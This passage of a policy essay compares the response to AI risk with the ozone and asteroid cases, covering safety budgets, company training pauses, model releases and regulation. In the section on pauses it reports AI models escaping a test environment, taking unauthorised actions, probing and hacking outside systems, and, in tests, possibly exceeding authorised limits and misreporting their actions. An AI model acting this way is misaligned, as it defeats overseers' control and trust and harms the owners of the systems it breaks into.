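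The ozone agreements became stricter at each step, whereas AI declarations became less strict until the Paris Call. The Paris Call is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, but far fewer countries support it.

### How much money goes to safety?

Nobody has a reliable total for spending on AI safety, partly because people count different things. A narrow definition covers only work on catastrophic risks by organisations outside the AI companies, while a wide one includes everything a company does to make its models behave well, much of which it would do anyway to please customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. That fraction includes informing the public and arguing for regulation, and the risks include economic disruption as well as catastrophe.

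Three figures illustrate the problem.

| Figure | What it covers | What makes it hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million a year | The whole budget of AISI | Some of its work concerns crime and other lesser harms |
| Nearly $10 billion in three months | Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, as estimated by Epoch AI | Includes serving customers and some safety research |
| 20 per cent of computing power | OpenAI's 2023 promise to research on controlling AI smarter than people | Referred only to computing the company had already secured, spread over four years |

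By the first two figures, Anthropic spends more on computing and infrastructure in a day than AISI spends on everything in a year. This exaggerates the gap between safety and capabilities, because some of Anthropic's computing goes to safety research. The way OpenAI defined its promise makes it look larger than it is. If a company's computing triples every year, a fifth of this year's amount is only about 2 per cent of what it will have in two years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received even the promised amount.

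Charles Jones's benchmark of 1 per cent of GDP would be more than $300 billion a year for the United States. If four leading companies each spent $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure and devoted a quarter of it to safety, which is probably generous, their safety spending would total $40 billion, about an eighth of the benchmark. Americans spent about $100 billion on Y2K over several years, roughly 1 per cent of their GDP in 1999.

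Low spending doesn't always mean a weak response, since $3 million a year was enough to find most large asteroids. But astronomers knew what a search would cost and achieve, and nobody can make the same estimate for a remedy for AI risk. Much of the loss from slowing AI down would also come from delayed sales and discoveries, which wouldn't appear in any safety budget.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

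Unexpectedly, two AI companies paused some of their own training. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The company attributed the slowdown to security and alignment concerns (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links that pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

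In September OpenAI paused training after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also confirmed that it had dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report its actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). The model was meant to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), so OpenAI gave up a product it expected customers to want.

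Anthropic's delay of its next generation of models from November to January was different because no accident prompted it. Amodei describes it as a proactive step to improve alignment and protect the model from theft, in an essay passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay does not affect any model Anthropic already sells (*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas, 2026).

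The companies' statements confirm that these pauses happened, but not how much the companies gave up. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) listed some less flattering explanations. The companies might have wanted to shut out competitors or control their spending before selling shares, or they might have run short of computing power. These explanations could account for a pause in training, but they fit the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra less well because OpenAI had already paid to train it.

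### Did the frontier slow down?

Releases continued throughout the autumn.

| 2026 | Held back | Released |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses frontier training | |
| Early September | | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| 22 September | | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) |
| Late September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| November | Anthropic postpones training its next generation | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) |

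The releases of 22 September came within hours of each other, ten days after Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, notes that they were cheaper versions of existing models, not a major step up in ability. Releasing cheaper models is compatible with slowing the development of the most advanced ones. Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 safeguards it had previously kept for a more advanced model.

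The November releases advanced the frontier. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 169 in September on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched it. The record therefore rose 5 points in nine or ten weeks, compared with the 2 to 3 points expected at the usual rate of 14 a year. Two scores are too few to prove that progress accelerated, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

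They also can't show that the pauses failed, because a pause in training delays models that would have come out months later, while finished models can still go on sale. Any effect should appear in 2027. OpenAI's cancelled model is a less encouraging example, because the company had released a successor by mid-November.

### When did the clock start?

The American spray-can ban came four years after the first credible warning about the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol came after thirteen. For asteroids, the gap between the first credible warning and the search was eighteen years. For AI, the gap depends almost entirely on which warning counts as the first credible one.

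| Warning | Years to the EU's AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|
| 1960: the mathematician Norbert Wiener warns that a machine may pursue a purpose its makers did not intend, faster than they can stop it | 64 |
| 2014: the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sets out how such a machine could cause extinction | 10 |
| 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and other researchers, describes how AI systems could cause accidents | 8 |
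| 2023: thousands of people, including leading AI researchers, call for a six-month pause | 1 |

Norbert Wiener's warning meets the rule for dating warnings because it described both the cause and a serious harm. But the machines he feared did not exist, whereas factories were already producing CFCs in large quantities when Molina and Rowland published their paper. The 2023 letter concerned systems already in use, but specialists had long known the idea. Bostrom's book is probably the fairest starting point, because it set out the danger in detail while the technology was advancing quickly. If we count from its publication, the first binding rule on AI took longer than the spray-can ban but less time than the ozone treaty or the asteroid search.

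The end of the interval is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks testing and reporting do not address the main danger would say the interval has not ended.

### Why a year's delay costs more

A delay of the same length can be more dangerous for one risk than for another. The EPA expected the world to lose 15.7 per cent of its ozone by 2050 without controls, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year if the loss were even. At that rate, the world would have lost about 3 percentage points during a thirteen-year wait for a treaty. The actual loss would probably have been smaller, because it was expected to speed up later.

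AI can change greatly while legislators are writing a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the draft contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, and they took effect more than four years after the proposal. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) reports that models took four years to go from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

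A response to AI can therefore take fewer calendar years than the ozone treaty did and still come too late. This comparison depends on the assumption that danger grows with capability. The danger would grow more slowly if better models also helped researchers make AI safe, but researchers would still need time for that work.

### Evidence against the prediction

The response to AI in 2026 was stronger than the previous few years had suggested it would be. The 2023 letter produced no firm policy, as Gizmodo recalls, and Elon Musk, who had signed it, started a rival AI company within months. Chesterman, writing before the autumn, found no consensus on AI and little willingness to act together. In June Amodei wrote that transparency laws, export controls and data collection had felt like all that was possible. By the end of November, rival companies had paused training and he was asking for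 an agency with the power to block training.

Past efforts also looked weak at a similar age. In 1986, twelve years after the first warning about CFCs, governments had only a treaty that set no limits on CFCs and a few national bans on spray cans. The Montreal Protocol came a year later. In 1992, twelve years after Alvarez's paper, astronomers had written a report recommending an asteroid search but had no programme to do it. Twelve years after Bostrom's book, AI is subject to a binding European law and American state laws, and there is a good deal of paid work on safety.

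This is a good reason not to treat the present response to AI as final. But by 1986 the American spray-can ban had nearly ended one major use of CFCs, and no AI law has had a comparable effect. AI companies also lack the prospect of a substitute product, which CFC makers had.

The kind of action taken fits the prediction better than its timing does. Companies and governments have mostly adopted measures that they can bear alone or that require little sacrifice, such as reports, outside evaluators, short delays and a hotline. They have not adopted a shared limit on capability, which would require rivals to share the burden and inspectors to check them. The voluntary White House Accord of September fits this pattern. Basu describes it as a one-page pact, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, that President Trump called "morally binding".

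US politics, as well as the lack of substitutes, could explain the weaker response. Trump opposed a slowdown, and his administration had rejected global governance before the July attack. A different president might have produced stronger rules under the same four conditions. The pauses came after AI agents had broken out of tests, which suggests that vivid signals influenced companies more than they usually influenced governments in the earlier cases.

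### The case for a modest response

Some people think that stronger action would do more harm than good, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe and a broad law could have bad effects of its own. Chesterman cites the American restrictions on stem-cell research in 2001, after which the country fell behind in the field. He also cites a 1984 law against computer crime so broad that, read literally, it made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail. He points to a dilemma described by the scholar David Collingridge: early rules are easy to impose, but nobody knows enough to write them well, while waiting brings knowledge but makes the problem harder to fix.

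Supporters of a modest response would accept the second half of that bargain. They can point out that product liability law already applies to AI, and that companies withdrew dangerous models without a regulator ordering them to. David Sacks treated the White House Accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Someone who expects a slowdown to remove very little risk may think a few reporting rules and some outside testing are the right amount of prevention.

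However, the companies' record of policing themselves is mixed. On the day they signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's later pauses suggest that it learned from the attack, but it was fortunate that the attack did so little damage. Liability is similarly limited, because a company can compensate the victims of an ordinary accident but not those of a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it.

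Chesterman would leave much of AI to existing law but wants firm prohibitions on systems that people could not control or contain. This approach keeps most of the benefits of a modest response. Governments would also need inspectors and legal powers in place before the evidence is conclusive, because a legislature that takes several years to act could not create them in time.
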